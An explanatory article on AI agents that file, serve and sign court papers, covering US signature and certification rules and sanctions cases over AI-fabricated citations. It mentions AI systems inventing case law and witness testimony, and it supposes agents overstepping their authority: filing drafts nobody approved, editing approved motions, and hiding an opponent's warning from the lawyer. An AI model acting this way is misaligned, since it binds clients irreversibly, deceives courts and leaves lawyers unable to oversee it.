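# Safeguards for AI agents that file, serve and sign legal documents

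## AI agents in law offices and the acts that bind a client

Some of what lawyers do changes a client's legal position immediately. Binding acts like these include filing a lawsuit and signing a settlement, and the client may not be able to back out afterward. Software has helped write legal documents for decades, but a person usually filed or signed them. Some of the software on sale to law firms in 2026 can also file and sign documents.

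An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and can act through other software, such as email or a court's website. A drafting tool produces text on request and leaves a person to act on it. Both may run on the same language model, and they differ mostly in access. A drafting tool becomes an agent when it has a mailbox, a password and permission to continue from one step to the next. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that made many lawyers wary of AI, ChatGPT was a drafting tool. It made up six judicial opinions, but lawyers submitted them to the court.

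The National Law Review's *From Human-in-the-Loop to Human-at-the-Helm* (2026), an article listed under the legal software company Filevine, compares an agent to a building foreman. The foreman is told to pour a foundation by Friday, learns that the concrete truck cannot come until Monday, and hires another crew at a fifty-percent premium without asking. The instruction was sound, but nobody had limited what the foreman could do to carry it out. Checking a text for errors, the usual precaution with a drafting tool, would not have caught the foreman's decision.

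### One case from intake to filing

Consumer bankruptcy illustrates the difference well because the work is repetitive and software companies have automated much of it. Suppose a woman in Tampa, Florida, can no longer pay her credit card bills and emails a law firm.

When an email arrives at a law office that uses a drafting tool, a paralegal reads it and asks the software for a reply to edit and send. An agent can itself read the email, recognise that the sender may be a new client, open a folder and flag the matter for a conflicts check (whether the firm already acts for someone on the other side). The National Law Review article lists these among the tasks an agent may do alone because they require no legal judgment. An agent with permission to send mail could also reply. An acknowledgement commits nobody, but a reply that quotes a fee or tells the sender that she qualifies for bankruptcy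 is more serious.

Next the firm collects her pay stubs and mortgage statements. It works out whether her income is low enough for Chapter 7, the kind of bankruptcy that cancels most debts without a repayment plan, and fills in the petition and its schedules of property and debts. Software can do nearly all of this. It can make mistakes, but a misread pay stub does her little harm if someone notices before the petition is filed.

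The client signs the document under penalty of perjury, and the lawyer signs it too. Software can add both names and the dates whether or not they have read it.

To submit the petition, someone logs in to the court's system with the lawyer's e-filing account, uploads the documents, pays the fee and confirms. An agent with the login can do the same. Once the petition is filed, the woman is a debtor in a bankruptcy case. Most creditors must stop trying to collect, and she needs the court's approval to get out of the case.

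After that, the agent may also read the notices the court sends and text the client the date of her meeting with the trustee, the official who examines her finances. That text is not a binding act, but if the date is wrong and she misses the meeting, the court may dismiss her case.

### Filing, service and signing

Filing means delivering a document to a court so that it becomes part of the case record. Under Rule 3 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawsuit begins when the plaintiff files a complaint. Filing in time can also preserve a right that would otherwise expire.

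Lawyers file in federal court through a web portal, CM/ECF (Case Management/Electronic Case Files). According to *Beyond ECF* (2026), the bankruptcy software company Glade's account of its own product, the portal accepts a PDF, enters it on the docket (the court's list of events in the case) and issues a Notice of Electronic Filing. It does not check whether the date beside a signature matches the filing date, or whether the document meets the district's form requirements. A defective petition can therefore enter the record as easily as a sound one and cause problems later.

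Service is the formal delivery of a legal document to another party. Serving a complaint brings the defendant under the court's power and starts the time limit for an answer, usually 21 days in federal court. A defendant who does nothing can lose by default. The federal rules ordinarily require an adult who is not a party to the case to deliver these first papers, so an agent could hire a process server but could not deliver them itself. For later papers, filing through the court's e-filing system also serves an opposing lawyer who has registered with it, so an agent that can file these papers can also serve them.

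Signing puts a person's name on a document as that person's own act. A signature on a contract or settlement shows agreement and usually makes the terms enforceable. A lawyer or party who signs a court paper vouches for its contents, and a federal court must strike an unsigned paper unless the lawyer or party promptly corrects the omission. A client can also be bound without a signature, because an ordinary email that accepts an offer can be enough to make a contract.

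### Who makes the rules

Several bodies govern these acts, and their powers overlap. Courts control what happens inside a case. The US Supreme Court issues the federal procedural rules under authority from Congress, each federal district adds local rules, and individual judges issue standing orders for their cases. State courts have their own procedural rules. A judge can sanction an improper filing, for example with a fine or an order to pay the opponent's fees.

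Conduct rules apply to lawyers in and out of court. State supreme courts generally adopt them, and a lawyer who breaks them can lose the licence to practise. State bars often investigate complaints and publish ethics opinions, which are usually advisory. Some have issued guidance on AI, including California's in 2026. The American Bar Association (ABA) is a voluntary body that cannot discipline lawyers. It writes Model Rules that states may adopt, often with changes to the wording. In England and Wales, the Civil Procedure Rules govern civil cases and the Solicitors Regulation Authority sets conduct rules for solicitors.

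Most of these rules are older than AI agents. In *Who supervises the system?*, Meyers and Adler (2026) credit the ABA with anticipating part of the change by extending Rule 5.3 on nonlawyer assistance to technology-enabled services and by issuing an ethics opinion on generative AI (Formal Opinion 512) in 2024. Both work at the law firm Akerman, one as chief executive and the other as director of AI governance. They argue that the profession designed supervision for people and for tools with a bounded task, and that an agent is neither, because it makes a series of choices across a whole piece of work and has "no license to lose".

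### What the products of 2026 do by themselves

Vendors use the word "agentic" loosely, and it is a poor guide to whether a product can file with a court. Glade suggests a better test to its customers, which is whether the software submits directly to the court's system or someone still logs in to finalise the filing.

Several products leave the last step to a person. LawSites (2025) described a tool by the Canadian company Caseway, for users of the practice-management software MyCase, that copies names and case details from earlier filings onto new court forms. InfoTrack sells an e-filing tool that takes the data for the filing form from the uploaded document, checks them, and leaves the filer to "review, approve, and submit". Mixus's product, unlike these tools, is an agent. Its presenter explained in *Email-Based AI Agents for Law Firms* (2026), a talk at CodeX, Stanford's centre for legal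 technology, that lawyers email the agent a task, it emails back the finished work, and they approve the result. Its emails go to the firm's own lawyers, so a lawyer has the chance to catch a mistake before it reaches a client or a court.

The big legal research companies have moved in the same direction. Meyers and Adler point to new systems from Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis that take in a matter, research it, draft motions and choose their own next steps, but do not list submission among the systems' tasks.

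Glade says its software does file directly with courts, in seven of the 94 federal bankruptcy districts: the three in Florida, plus Idaho, South Carolina, western Washington and western Pennsylvania. The "94" in the page's title refers to sorting the notices that courts send out, a less consequential task. Before filing, the software blocks a petition that lacks required information, such as the date on which the debtor completed credit counselling, and gives documents a status such as "Approved" or "Needs Review". It also generates signatures and dates across the whole packet, so that every signature line carries the filing date. Glade presents this as a way to avoid a common reason for rejection, which is that staff prepare a petition one day and file it the next.

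This fix warrants some caution. A debtor's signature is a sworn statement, and the date beside it should record when she signed. If software fills in the date to match the filing, the packet will pass a clerk's check even if the client last saw her papers a week earlier. Glade may well have a safeguard for this, but its description mentions a flag that the attorney clears and no step at which a lawyer or the client approves each petition before it goes to the court.

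A firm can have software file documents for it without a specialised product. Skyvern's *How to Automate Legal and Court Filing Submissions on E-Filing Portals* (2026) promotes an AI system that operates a web browser. Skyvern says that the system works through CM/ECF, PACER (the federal courts' service for case records) and state filing systems, and that it adapts when a court redesigns its pages. Because such a tool uses the same screens as a human filer, the portal need not change for an agent to use it, and the lawyer's login may be the only barrier.

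All of this comes from vendors, so it is fair evidence that software that submits court papers is on the market, but poor evidence of how well it works. Glade does not report how many petitions its software has filed or its error rate.

### How many lawyers use agents

Lawyers now commonly use AI of some kind. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) takes its headline figure from a survey of more than 700 lawyers. The State Bar of Texas (2026) found that use among the state's attorneys had risen from 30% in 2024 to 62%. *Which AI Product Is Most Popular Among Law Firms?* (Ambrogi, 2026) reports that 94% of the more than 500 firms in the International Legal Technology Association's survey were using or exploring generative AI. The leading uses were drafting-tool work (first drafts, meeting notes, legal research and summaries), each at between 73% and 79% of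 firms.

Reported use of agents is much lower. The best figures come from the Thomson Reuters Institute's *2026 AI in Professional Services Report* (2026), in which 16% of respondents at law firms and 18% of those in corporate legal departments said their organisation used agentic AI. *AI in the legal profession* (Black, 2026) reports that, among the law firms, another 19% planned to use it, 30% were considering it and 35% had no plans to.

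The institute surveyed 1,514 people in 27 countries in October and November 2025, of whom 39% were in the United States and 18% in the United Kingdom. Respondents also included accountants, risk managers and government lawyers. The institute drew the names from lists supplied by Thomson Reuters, which sells AI to law firms, and screened out people unfamiliar with AI. Both choices probably raised the figure.

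Bloomberg Law's *Agentic AI, the Next Big Thing, Still Unknown to Many Lawyers* (2025) reports a far lower number from about the same time. Only about 5% of its more than 750 respondents had used an AI agent for work, including 12% of in-house lawyers and 4% of those at law firms. More than half did not know what AI agents were. The two surveys conflict less than they seem to, because Bloomberg Law asked lawyers what they had done themselves, while the institute asked about their organisations. A large firm can count as a user because one department uses agents, even if most of its lawyers never have.

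Neither survey counts agents that file, serve or sign documents. The institute gave respondents an example of agentic AI that researches the law, drafts a document, looks for pitfalls and revises it without step-by-step guidance. A firm using such a system could answer yes even if its software never files, serves or signs anything. On these data, the share of firms whose agents perform binding acts must be smaller than 16%, perhaps much smaller, and nobody seems to have measured it.

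The numbers are also a year old. In *Agentic AI following GenAI’s growth trajectory in legal*, Warren notes that organisation-wide use of generative AI in law firms and legal departments rose from 14% at the start of 2024 to 43% two years later, and expects agents to follow a similar path. Warren works for the institute, and a forecast by analogy is weak evidence. Still, agent use at the end of 2026 is likely to be higher than these surveys show.

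### What an agent's act leaves open

If an agent files the Tampa petition overnight with the wrong income on it, the responsibility could fall on the lawyer whose account the agent used, the firm, the software's maker, or the client, whose name is on a sworn statement. Bloomberg Government's *ABA Highlights AI’s Challenges for Legal Education and Liability* (2026) reports that an ABA task force left courts to divide fault among developers, data providers and lawyers case by case.

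The answer matters more when no one can undo the act. The debtor can usually correct an income figure by filing an amended form, but she cannot un-file the petition. If the right figure makes her ineligible for Chapter 7, she is in a case she should never have started. A mistaken email to the firm's own staff wastes a few minutes. Any sensible limit on an agent has to account for that difference.

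One American lawyer told the Thomson Reuters Institute that agentic AI "removes oversight a step too far", and that prompting a system and reviewing its result felt safer than letting it act. The National Law Review article proposes a compromise in which the agent does the work but may send nothing to a client, an opponent or a court until a human clicks to release it. That would have stopped the overnight petition, but the lawyer would have caught the wrong income figure only by comparing it with the pay stubs before clicking. In a practice that files fifty bankruptcies a month, the lawyer would have to make that comparison fifty times a month.

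## What a signature on a court paper certifies

A lawyer who files a petition online also signs it by doing so. By signing, the lawyer assures the judge that a lawyer has looked into the matter and stands behind the paper, and the judge can punish the lawyer if that is untrue. An AI agent with the lawyer's login can file the paper under the lawyer's name even when no lawyer has looked into the matter. Federal Rule 11 sets out what a signer vouches for, and Federal Rule 5(d)(3)(C) sets out what counts as a signature online.

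### Rule 11

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which applies to civil cases in the federal trial courts, requires at least one attorney of record (a lawyer who has formally appeared in the case) to sign every pleading, written motion and other paper. A party without a lawyer must sign personally. Bankruptcy courts have a nearly identical rule, Bankruptcy Rule 9011, and many states have similar rules.

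*The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement* (Richmond, 2025) explains that a lawyer must sign in the lawyer's own name, not the firm's or the client's. Under 28 U.S.C. § 1654, parties conduct their cases "personally or by counsel", so a nonlawyer cannot sign for anyone else, even with a power of attorney. An AI agent is neither the party nor counsel, so it could not sign a client's motion in its own name.

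Anyone who presents a paper to the court certifies four things under Rule 11(b):

- the paper has no improper purpose, such as harassment or delay;
- its legal arguments rest on existing law, or on a nonfrivolous argument for changing the law;
- its factual claims have evidence behind them, or are marked as likely to have it after further investigation;
- its denials of the other side's facts fit the evidence, or reasonably reflect a lack of information.

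The signer vouches for a court paper to the best of their knowledge and belief, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", but does not guarantee that it is right. The committee that revised the rule in 1983 said these circumstances included how much time the signer had and whether the facts had to come from the client. A lawyer hired the day before a deadline can do less than one with three months. Judges ask what the lawyer knew or should have known when presenting the paper, and they try to ignore what came out later. Checking that a cited case exists takes a few minutes, so a lawyer will rarely have a good reason to skip it.

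Rule 11 does not prohibit software from doing part of the inquiry. An agent can compare the income figure in a petition with the pay stubs, probably faster than a paralegal can. But the lawyer has to form their own belief based on that comparison, and a lawyer who never looks at it has not done so.

The leading authority on this personal duty is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989). A trial judge had sanctioned both a law firm and the partner who signed its papers, but the Court held that the rule then in force allowed sanctions only against the signer. It reasoned that a lawyer who signs a paper represents that "he personally has applied his own judgment", and that he cannot delegate this task to a colleague. Presumably he cannot delegate it to software either.

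Since a 1993 amendment, a court that sanctions a partner, associate or employee must hold the firm jointly responsible unless the circumstances are exceptional. The amendment did not change the signer's own duty. A firm that runs an agent through a junior associate's account therefore cannot expect the associate to bear the whole penalty.

Under the same amendment, an opponent who wants sanctions must serve the motion on the signer and wait 21 days before filing it with the court. If the signer withdraws or corrects the paper in that time, the opponent cannot file the motion. A judge who acts without a motion need not offer this chance, and Richmond reports that the federal appeals courts disagree on what the judge must then find. Some ask only whether the lawyer behaved reasonably. Others, including the Second Circuit in New York, require bad faith, which would be difficult to show against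 a lawyer who did not know that an agent had filed anything.

The 21 days would help the woman in Tampa less than they would help an ordinary litigant, because Bankruptcy Rule 9011 makes an exception for the petition that opens the case. An opponent can ask for sanctions over an improper petition immediately. A 21-day wait would keep her creditors from collecting for three weeks.

### When a login counts as a signature

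In *Becker v. Montgomery* (2001), the Supreme Court read "signed" in Rule 11 to mean a handwritten name, unless a court's local rules on electronic filing provided otherwise. Electronic filing soon became standard, and since December 2018 a national rule, Rule 5(d)(3)(C), has treated a filing as a person's signature if it is made through that person's e-filing account and authorized by that person, with their name on the signature block.

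In *King v. Whitmer*, a failed challenge to the 2020 election result in Michigan, the plaintiffs' lawyers argued that a court could not sanction an attorney whose name was typed rather than handwritten. The judge called the argument frivolous. On appeal, the Sixth Circuit upheld most of the sanctions but reversed them for two lawyers who had not signed the complaints or the motion, so who signs a paper can still affect who is sanctioned for it.

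The important word for an agent in Rule 5(d)(3)(C) is "authorized", which the drafters did not define. Their note, reproduced in *2018-2019 Amendments to the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure Approved* (2018), only repeats the rule's sentence. Court staff could easily overlook the word. The U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland's *Operational Impact Assessment of Amendments* (2018), a chart for adapting local procedures, summarizes the change as a name on a signature block plus a CM/ECF user name and password. By that summary, anything with the password can sign, but the rule also requires the account holder to have authorized the filing.

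### Three ways an agent might file

No court appears to have applied Rule 5(d)(3)(C) to an AI agent, so the answers have to come from the rule's text and older law on signatures.

If a lawyer reads and approves a finished motion and the agent uploads it through the lawyer's account, the signature is valid. The rule does not require the account holder to do the typing or clicking, and the law has never required signers to use their own hand. A U.S. Department of Justice opinion on whether a president must sign bills personally traces that principle through English and early American cases. The risk is that the agent changes the motion after the lawyer approves it. If it cuts a paragraph to meet the page limit, the motion on the docket is not the one the lawyer authorized.

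**The agent submits a draft that nobody approved.** The account and the name on the signature block are the lawyer's, but the lawyer did not authorize the filing. Under the plain words of the rule, the paper is unsigned. An opponent could argue that the lawyer authorized whatever the agent did by giving it the password. That argument has some force in practice, because the docket entry looks the same as any other and the lawyer would have to prove the lack of approval. It is weaker as a reading of the text, because the account holder must authorize the filing itself, not just the use of the account.

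**The lawyer has authorized routine filings in advance.** Suppose a bankruptcy lawyer tells an agent to file each client's credit counselling certificate as soon as it arrives. The rule does not expressly require separate authorization for each paper, so a standing instruction may well be enough for a signature. Rule 11(b) still applies to each paper. For a certificate that the agent passes on unchanged, a reasonable inquiry might consist of testing the system and checking samples of its work. That would not be enough for a motion, because a lawyer cannot hold a belief about arguments that do not exist yet. A lawyer who authorizes motions in advance may be worse off than one whose agent files without authorization, because the first lawyer has validly signed a paper without making the inquiry that the signature certifies.

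The version of Rule 11 in *Pavelic* required the signer to certify having read the paper, but the rule has not mentioned reading since it was amended in 1993. This may leave a little room to sign a paper without reading it. Doing so would be rash if the paper contains a legal argument, because the signer still has to vouch for that argument.

### If there is no valid signature

A federal clerk may not refuse a filing merely for a defect of form, so an unsigned paper still reaches the docket, and the electronic filing system sends it to registered opponents as usual. Under Rule 11(a), the court must strike the paper unless a proper signature follows promptly after someone points out the omission.

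Judges usually let a filer fix a defective signature. Richmond describes a Wisconsin case in which a company officer who was not a lawyer signed the company's answer to a lawsuit. The plaintiffs asked the judge to treat the answer as worthless and enter judgment for them. The judge instead treated it as unsigned and gave the company 20 days to file one with a lawyer's signature. In *Becker*, a prisoner had typed his name on a notice of appeal, and the Supreme Court let him add a signature after the deadline. A lawyer whose agent files a useful motion without approval can therefore probably save it by reading and signing it, after which the lawyer vouches for it as for any other motion.

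The time to correct an unsigned paper can start when the other side emails or calls about it. In *Marcure v. Lynn*, the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court based in Chicago, held that mailed notice was enough, even without evidence that the plaintiff had checked his mailbox. It also held that a court must strike an unsigned paper that nobody promptly corrects. If an agent reads the firm's mail and archives the warning without telling the lawyer, the lawyer may miss the chance to correct the agent's filing.

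A lawyer can also be sanctioned for a paper they did not sign. Under Rule 11(b), a lawyer can present a paper by "later advocating it", for example by relying on the agent's motion at a hearing. A lawyer who wants to disavow the paper should tell the court quickly, and will need records of what the agent did and what the lawyer approved.

### Sharing the password

Law firms had to deal with shared logins long before AI agents. On September 21, 2012, the Florida Bar issued Ethics Opinion 12-2 on whether a lawyer may let a paralegal file through the lawyer's account on the state's e-filing portal. According to Ezel's *The Florida Bar Ethics Opinions* (2026), a software vendor's guide, the opinion permits this only if the nonlawyer is trusted and supervised and the lawyer has reviewed and approved the documents. The lawyer remains responsible for the filing and should monitor use of the portal.

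The opinion concerns people, and trust in a paralegal rests partly on things that don't apply to software, such as the risk of losing a job. If its conditions did extend to software, they would allow an agent to submit an approved motion but not to rely on a standing authorization, because the lawyer has to review the documents before anyone files them. A newer Florida proposal deals with AI agents directly and would bar them from activities that require a lawyer's own judgment, as Robert (2026) reports in *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines*.

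A bar opinion does not change a court's terms for using its filing system. The federal judiciary's model local rules on electronic filing, written in the early 2000s, forbid lawyers to let anyone but an "authorized agent" use their passwords. That exception is poor support for giving a password to an AI agent, because in agency law an agent is a person or organisation that acts for someone else, and the drafters were presumably thinking of secretaries and paralegals. Individual courts have their own versions of the rules, so a firm has to check the terms of each court in which it files.

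Security measures are also designed for human filers. In 2025 the federal courts began requiring filers to enter a one-time code as well as a password. A code sent to the lawyer's phone at least alerts the lawyer that someone is logging in, but the lawyer gets no such alert if the firm sends the codes to the agent. Some courts let support staff register for their own filing logins, which show who submitted a paper. Similar logins for software would be useful, but no court seems to offer them.

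### Certification rules written for AI

Courts have begun to adapt signature rules to AI, mainly because of fabricated citations, which refer to cases, quotations or holdings that do not exist. Florida's appeal judges asked for changes to the state's signature rule after seeing AI-generated briefs with errors, according to The Florida Bar. The Florida Supreme Court's *In re: Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (2026) amended the rule, effective June 15, 2026. Everyone who signs a filing in the state's courts, with or without a law licence, now represents that its legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited". Judges can impose penalties for a false representation, from a reprimand to dismissal of the case.

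Under Florida's wording, a signer vouches for a document's "good grounds" only to the best of the signer's knowledge, but vouches for its citations without that qualification. A lawyer who checked carefully and still missed a fabricated case has therefore made a false representation, though the judge need not punish it. The signer also represents having read the document. If an agent files under a standing authorization, the signature might be valid in federal court, but in a Florida state court the statement that the signer read the document would be untrue every time.

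A day after the Florida ruling, a federal magistrate judge in Jacksonville proposed similar words for Rule 11. *Rules Suggestion* (Barksdale, 2026) would add a fifth certification, that "the legal authorities exist and are accurately cited". In the federal rule, the opening phrase about knowledge and reasonable inquiry would apply to this certification, so a careful lawyer who missed a fabrication would have a defence. According to The Law Reporters' *US Judge Urges Nationwide Rule to Curb Fake AI-generated Case Citations*, the federal committee on civil rules was due to consider the proposal in October 2026.

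By contrast, the New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) created Part 161 of the court rules, in force since June 1. Part 161 sets a policy that courts should not prohibit the use of AI in preparing papers or require filers to disclose it. It also offers a model rule that individual judges may adopt. Under the model rule, a person who uses AI must understand the tool's limits, review the paper carefully and independently ensure that it contains nothing fabricated. The signature then certifies that the paper is free of fabrications and that the review took place.

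The second certification matters more for agents. If an agent files a brief that no person has reviewed, this certification is false even if every citation is real and the brief is otherwise flawless. The model rule covers papers served on an opponent as well as those filed with the court, including affidavits, so it would apply to most of what a litigation agent could send out in a case.

New York's courts followed this on October 26 with a guide for lawyers on the risks of preparing court papers with AI. According to *紐約州法院祭AI指引 律師提交文件須防「幻覺」* (何, 2026), the guide recommends checking everything the AI produced against an established research database such as Westlaw or LexisNexis and keeping a written record of the checks. For a firm that uses an agent, this record would also be the best evidence that a person reviewed a paper before it went out.

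Connecticut's judges require lawyers and self-represented litigants to verify AI-generated citations and evidence independently, and Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* reports that those who don't could lose their cases. In California, the Santa Clara County Superior Court's *General Court and Administration Local Rules* place responsibility for AI output on the person who "authorizes or uses it". That wording suits agents better than most, because it covers a lawyer who started the software and never saw the result.

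### Whether filers should have to disclose AI

Individual judges started asking about AI soon after *Mata v. Avianca*. In 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, ordered lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI for a filing or that a human would check what it wrote. Some later orders require more detail. Justice Peter Weinmann of the New York Supreme Court (a trial court) had lawyers name the program, identify the parts of the filing it produced and certify their accuracy, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating AI Disclosure Rules in New York Courts* (2025).

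The two states have since turned against such orders, Florida more firmly than New York. Florida's chief justice told the lower courts that they "may not" impose disclosure or certification requirements for AI, because a patchwork of local orders had developed. New York's Part 161 advises that filers "should not be required" to disclose. In the federal system, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi considered a rule on AI in 2024 and rejected it, as JD Supra's *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule* (2025) notes.

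The main argument against disclosure is that signers already have the duties that matter. The committee behind New York's policy thought the best protection was a certification "implicit in the act of signing the paper" (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *NY Court System Proposes Permissive AI Policy for Attorneys*, 2026). Law Week Colorado's *Rule 11 Is enough* points out that the judge in *Mata* needed no AI rule to sanction the lawyers. In a review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss recent work, the researcher Gunder also warns that badly drafted orders may discourage lawyers from using helpful tools and make a judge look biased against technology.

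A label also becomes less useful to a judge as AI becomes common. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, cites a sample of 1,600 federal civil complaints in which detection software flagged about 1% as AI-written in 2023 and about 18% in 2026. The research services that lawyers use every day now also include generative AI. If most lawyers must tick the box, a tick will not help anyone find the bad filings.

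Supporters of disclosure can answer that existing duties have not stopped the problem. Williams, who works at a New York appeals court, cites a database with more than 2,293 incidents of AI hallucination. Rodriguez (2026), in *Harboring No Hallucinations*, observes that *Mata* was supposed to be a cautionary tale, doubts whether Rule 11 deters such filings, and proposes to amend it. A separate certificate might make a lawyer stop and check where a routine signature does not. It could also warn the judge about mistakes that a check of the citations will miss. Williams gives the example of a controlling decision that the AI left out. Nothing in the text points to the missing decision, so a reviewer would have to redo the research to find it.

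The opponents seem to have the better case on drafting. Nobody has shown that disclosure reduces fabricated citations, and a lawyer too careless to look up a case may also fill in the form incorrectly. But an agent's actions are a different matter, and none of these rules requires lawyers to disclose them. Judge Starr and Justice Weinmann asked how a lawyer wrote a paper, but not whether a person had submitted it. A judge can look up a citation but cannot tell from the docket whether anyone approved the filing, and the signature depends on that approval under Rule 5(d)(3)(C). A one-line statement that a named lawyer approved the exact document would give the judge that information.

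### Why software cannot swear a declaration

Under 28 U.S.C. § 1746, a witness can give a court written evidence without a notary by declaring "under penalty of perjury" that the statement is true, then signing and dating it. Debtors make the same kind of declaration when they sign a bankruptcy petition.

An AI agent cannot make a declaration under penalty of perjury. The statute covers written statements signed by a "person", and software is not a person in law. Perjury means willfully stating something that one does not believe to be true, and it can lead to prison. A court cannot imprison a program, and a prosecutor would have great trouble proving what it believed. For some purposes, such as a motion to decide a case without a trial, the witness must also speak from personal knowledge. An agent's logs may record exactly when it sent an email, but a human has to vouch for the logs.

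The federal rules no longer require a certificate of service when a lawyer serves a paper through the court's e-filing system. But if an agent emails the paper to an opponent who has agreed to that method, someone other than the agent must certify the delivery when the paper is filed.

An agent can prepare a declaration for a human to sign, but filing it does not sign it for the witness. Under Rule 5(d)(3)(C), a filing counts as the signature of the account holder, who is usually the lawyer. Rule 5 also used to let federal courts accept papers "verified" (sworn) electronically under local rules, but a 2018 amendment removed that wording. In bankruptcy cases, the lawyer's authorization cannot replace the debtor's oath, and many courts make the lawyer keep the debtor's original signature on paper. In a 2016 California case, *In re Mayfield*, a bankruptcy judge refused to accept a signature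 made through DocuSign, an electronic signing service, as an original. The judge worried that a debtor could later claim that a relative or roommate with access to the computer had signed. Some courts have since relaxed their rules, but they still require proof that the debtor signed.

The form in § 1746 includes the date of signing. If software like Glade's enters a later filing date instead, the debtor is the one who has made a false statement under penalty of perjury. If the woman in Tampa signs on Monday and the agent corrects her income on Wednesday, she has sworn to the old figure, so she needs to read the new schedule and sign again before anyone files it.

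## What courts have punished so far

Courts have been sanctioning lawyers over AI-written papers since 2023. The first well-known case was *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury suit against an airline. The passenger's lawyer used ChatGPT to research a reply to the airline's motion to dismiss. He could not appear in the federal court in Manhattan, so a colleague signed and filed the reply without reading the cases it cited.

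The airline's lawyers told the judge they could not find several of the cases, and he ordered the passenger's lawyers to provide copies. They submitted text that ChatGPT had produced. In June 2023 the judge imposed a single $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm, and made them write to the real judges named on the invented opinions. He found bad faith because of their "acts of conscious avoidance and false and misleading statements to the Court", according to a guide to these cases by Vaquill, a legal data company. He added that the record would have looked quite different if they had told the truth early. The passenger also lost his lawsuit, but only because he had sued too late.

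Since then, judges have punished lawyers for failing to check court papers, for persisting in errors or covering them up after someone pointed them out, or for both. They usually punish persistence and cover-ups more severely than the failure to check.

### Papers that nobody checked

The most alarming recent example centered on invented testimony rather than a fabricated citation. In *State v. Sandoval*, a New Mexico lawyer was appealing his client's murder conviction and life sentence. *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal* (Scarcella, 2026) reports that the lawyer gave ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript and other case materials, presuming that it would produce "a bulletproof summary". According to Bot Mutiny's *NM Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026), the resulting brief contained testimony from four people who did not exist, two of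 them described as police officers. It also attributed false testimony to real witnesses.

The lawyer admitted that he had signed and filed the brief without verifying it. In September 2026 the state's supreme court held him in contempt, ordered him to pay $5,000, referred him for discipline, and barred him from appearing before it until the disciplinary process ends. He had not told his client that the brief was false or that the court was considering sanctions. The court struck all the briefs in the appeal and appointed a public defender, who can start again, but the client has lost time while serving a life sentence.

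A lawyer could have looked up every case in that brief and still missed the invented witnesses. Finding them required comparing the brief with the trial record, which takes much longer than looking up a citation. The citation certifications Florida has adopted would not have covered this problem, but the older duty to have evidence for factual claims does.

*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware case in which the lawyer at fault chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a pilot of an AI search tool, Perplexity Enterprise. He used the tool to help draft and condense arguments and left the citation checking to a junior attorney and a paralegal. The brief submitted to the Court of Chancery, the state's business court, contained fictitious citations and fabricated quotations.

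In her order requiring the lawyer to explain himself, *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026), the judge called the duty to make a reasonable inquiry "nondelegable". She wrote that a lawyer cannot meet it by "relying on a paralegal, much less on an artificial intelligence program". In November she fined him $2,500 for failing to verify the brief but did not penalise the firm, according to Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500*. Will had ruled for his clients on the point the brief addressed in February, a few days after the errors came to light.

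Checking can also fail on both sides of a case. In one Mississippi lawsuit, the lawyers for each side filed fabricated citations.

A federal case in Delaware parallels an agent's work more closely than most because it involved local counsel, a lawyer admitted in the district who works with lawyers from elsewhere and often files what they have written. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the local counsel said he received the brief at the last minute, though he accepted responsibility for its errors. The magistrate judge found that all three lawyers on the brief had broken the conduct rules, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only the other two.

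A lawyer whose agent hands over a motion ten minutes before a deadline would be unwise to count on similar leniency. The judge in Delaware had two other lawyers to fine, but if an agent wrote the motion, the lawyer who filed it may be the only person a judge can fine.

A court can act on fictitious citations without establishing that AI was involved. On December 4, 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court decided *State v. Smith*, a criminal appeal in which the brief cited two fictitious cases. The lawyer said she had not used generative AI for that part of the brief and could not explain where the cases came from. Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026) reports that the court did not decide whether she had used it. The court removed the citations and the arguments that relied on them, referred her to its disciplinary counsel, and repeated that lawyers must verify their authorities whether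 or not they use AI.

### Persistence and false explanations

Judges often treat a lawyer's response to the first warning as more serious than the original mistake. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, fined a lawyer $2,500. It found that she had used AI to draft most or all of a reply brief, had not checked it, and had not been forthcoming when asked about it. According to Vaquill's guide, the court wrote that she would probably have received a lesser sanction if she had accepted responsibility. The same guide reports that in June 2026 the Ninth Circuit, on the west coast, fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. The court said it might have been more lenient if they had disclosed their use of AI and apologised when they moved to correct the brief.

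By contrast, a lawyer in the federal district court in Delaware received only a warning in August 2026. He too had filed erroneous arguments written by AI, but he quickly told the court and the other side and took full responsibility.

Giving a court a false explanation for an AI error can be worse than giving none. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a federal prosecutor in North Carolina used AI to draft a brief that contained fabricated quotations and misstated what courts had held. The judge found that he had submitted it knowingly and was not candid afterwards. The judge would ordinarily have imposed a serious sanction, but issued only a public reprimand because the prosecutor had already suffered professionally. Brinsa describes an investigation by the Justice Department's misconduct office that appears to concern the same events, although the office's published summary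 does not name the lawyer. The investigators found that the lawyer had told the court he had filed a draft by mistake, without mentioning AI.

That excuse will be more plausible from a lawyer who uses an agent, because an agent with access to the firm's folders and an e-filing account could file the wrong draft. A judge who has heard the excuse before will want to see the firm's records.

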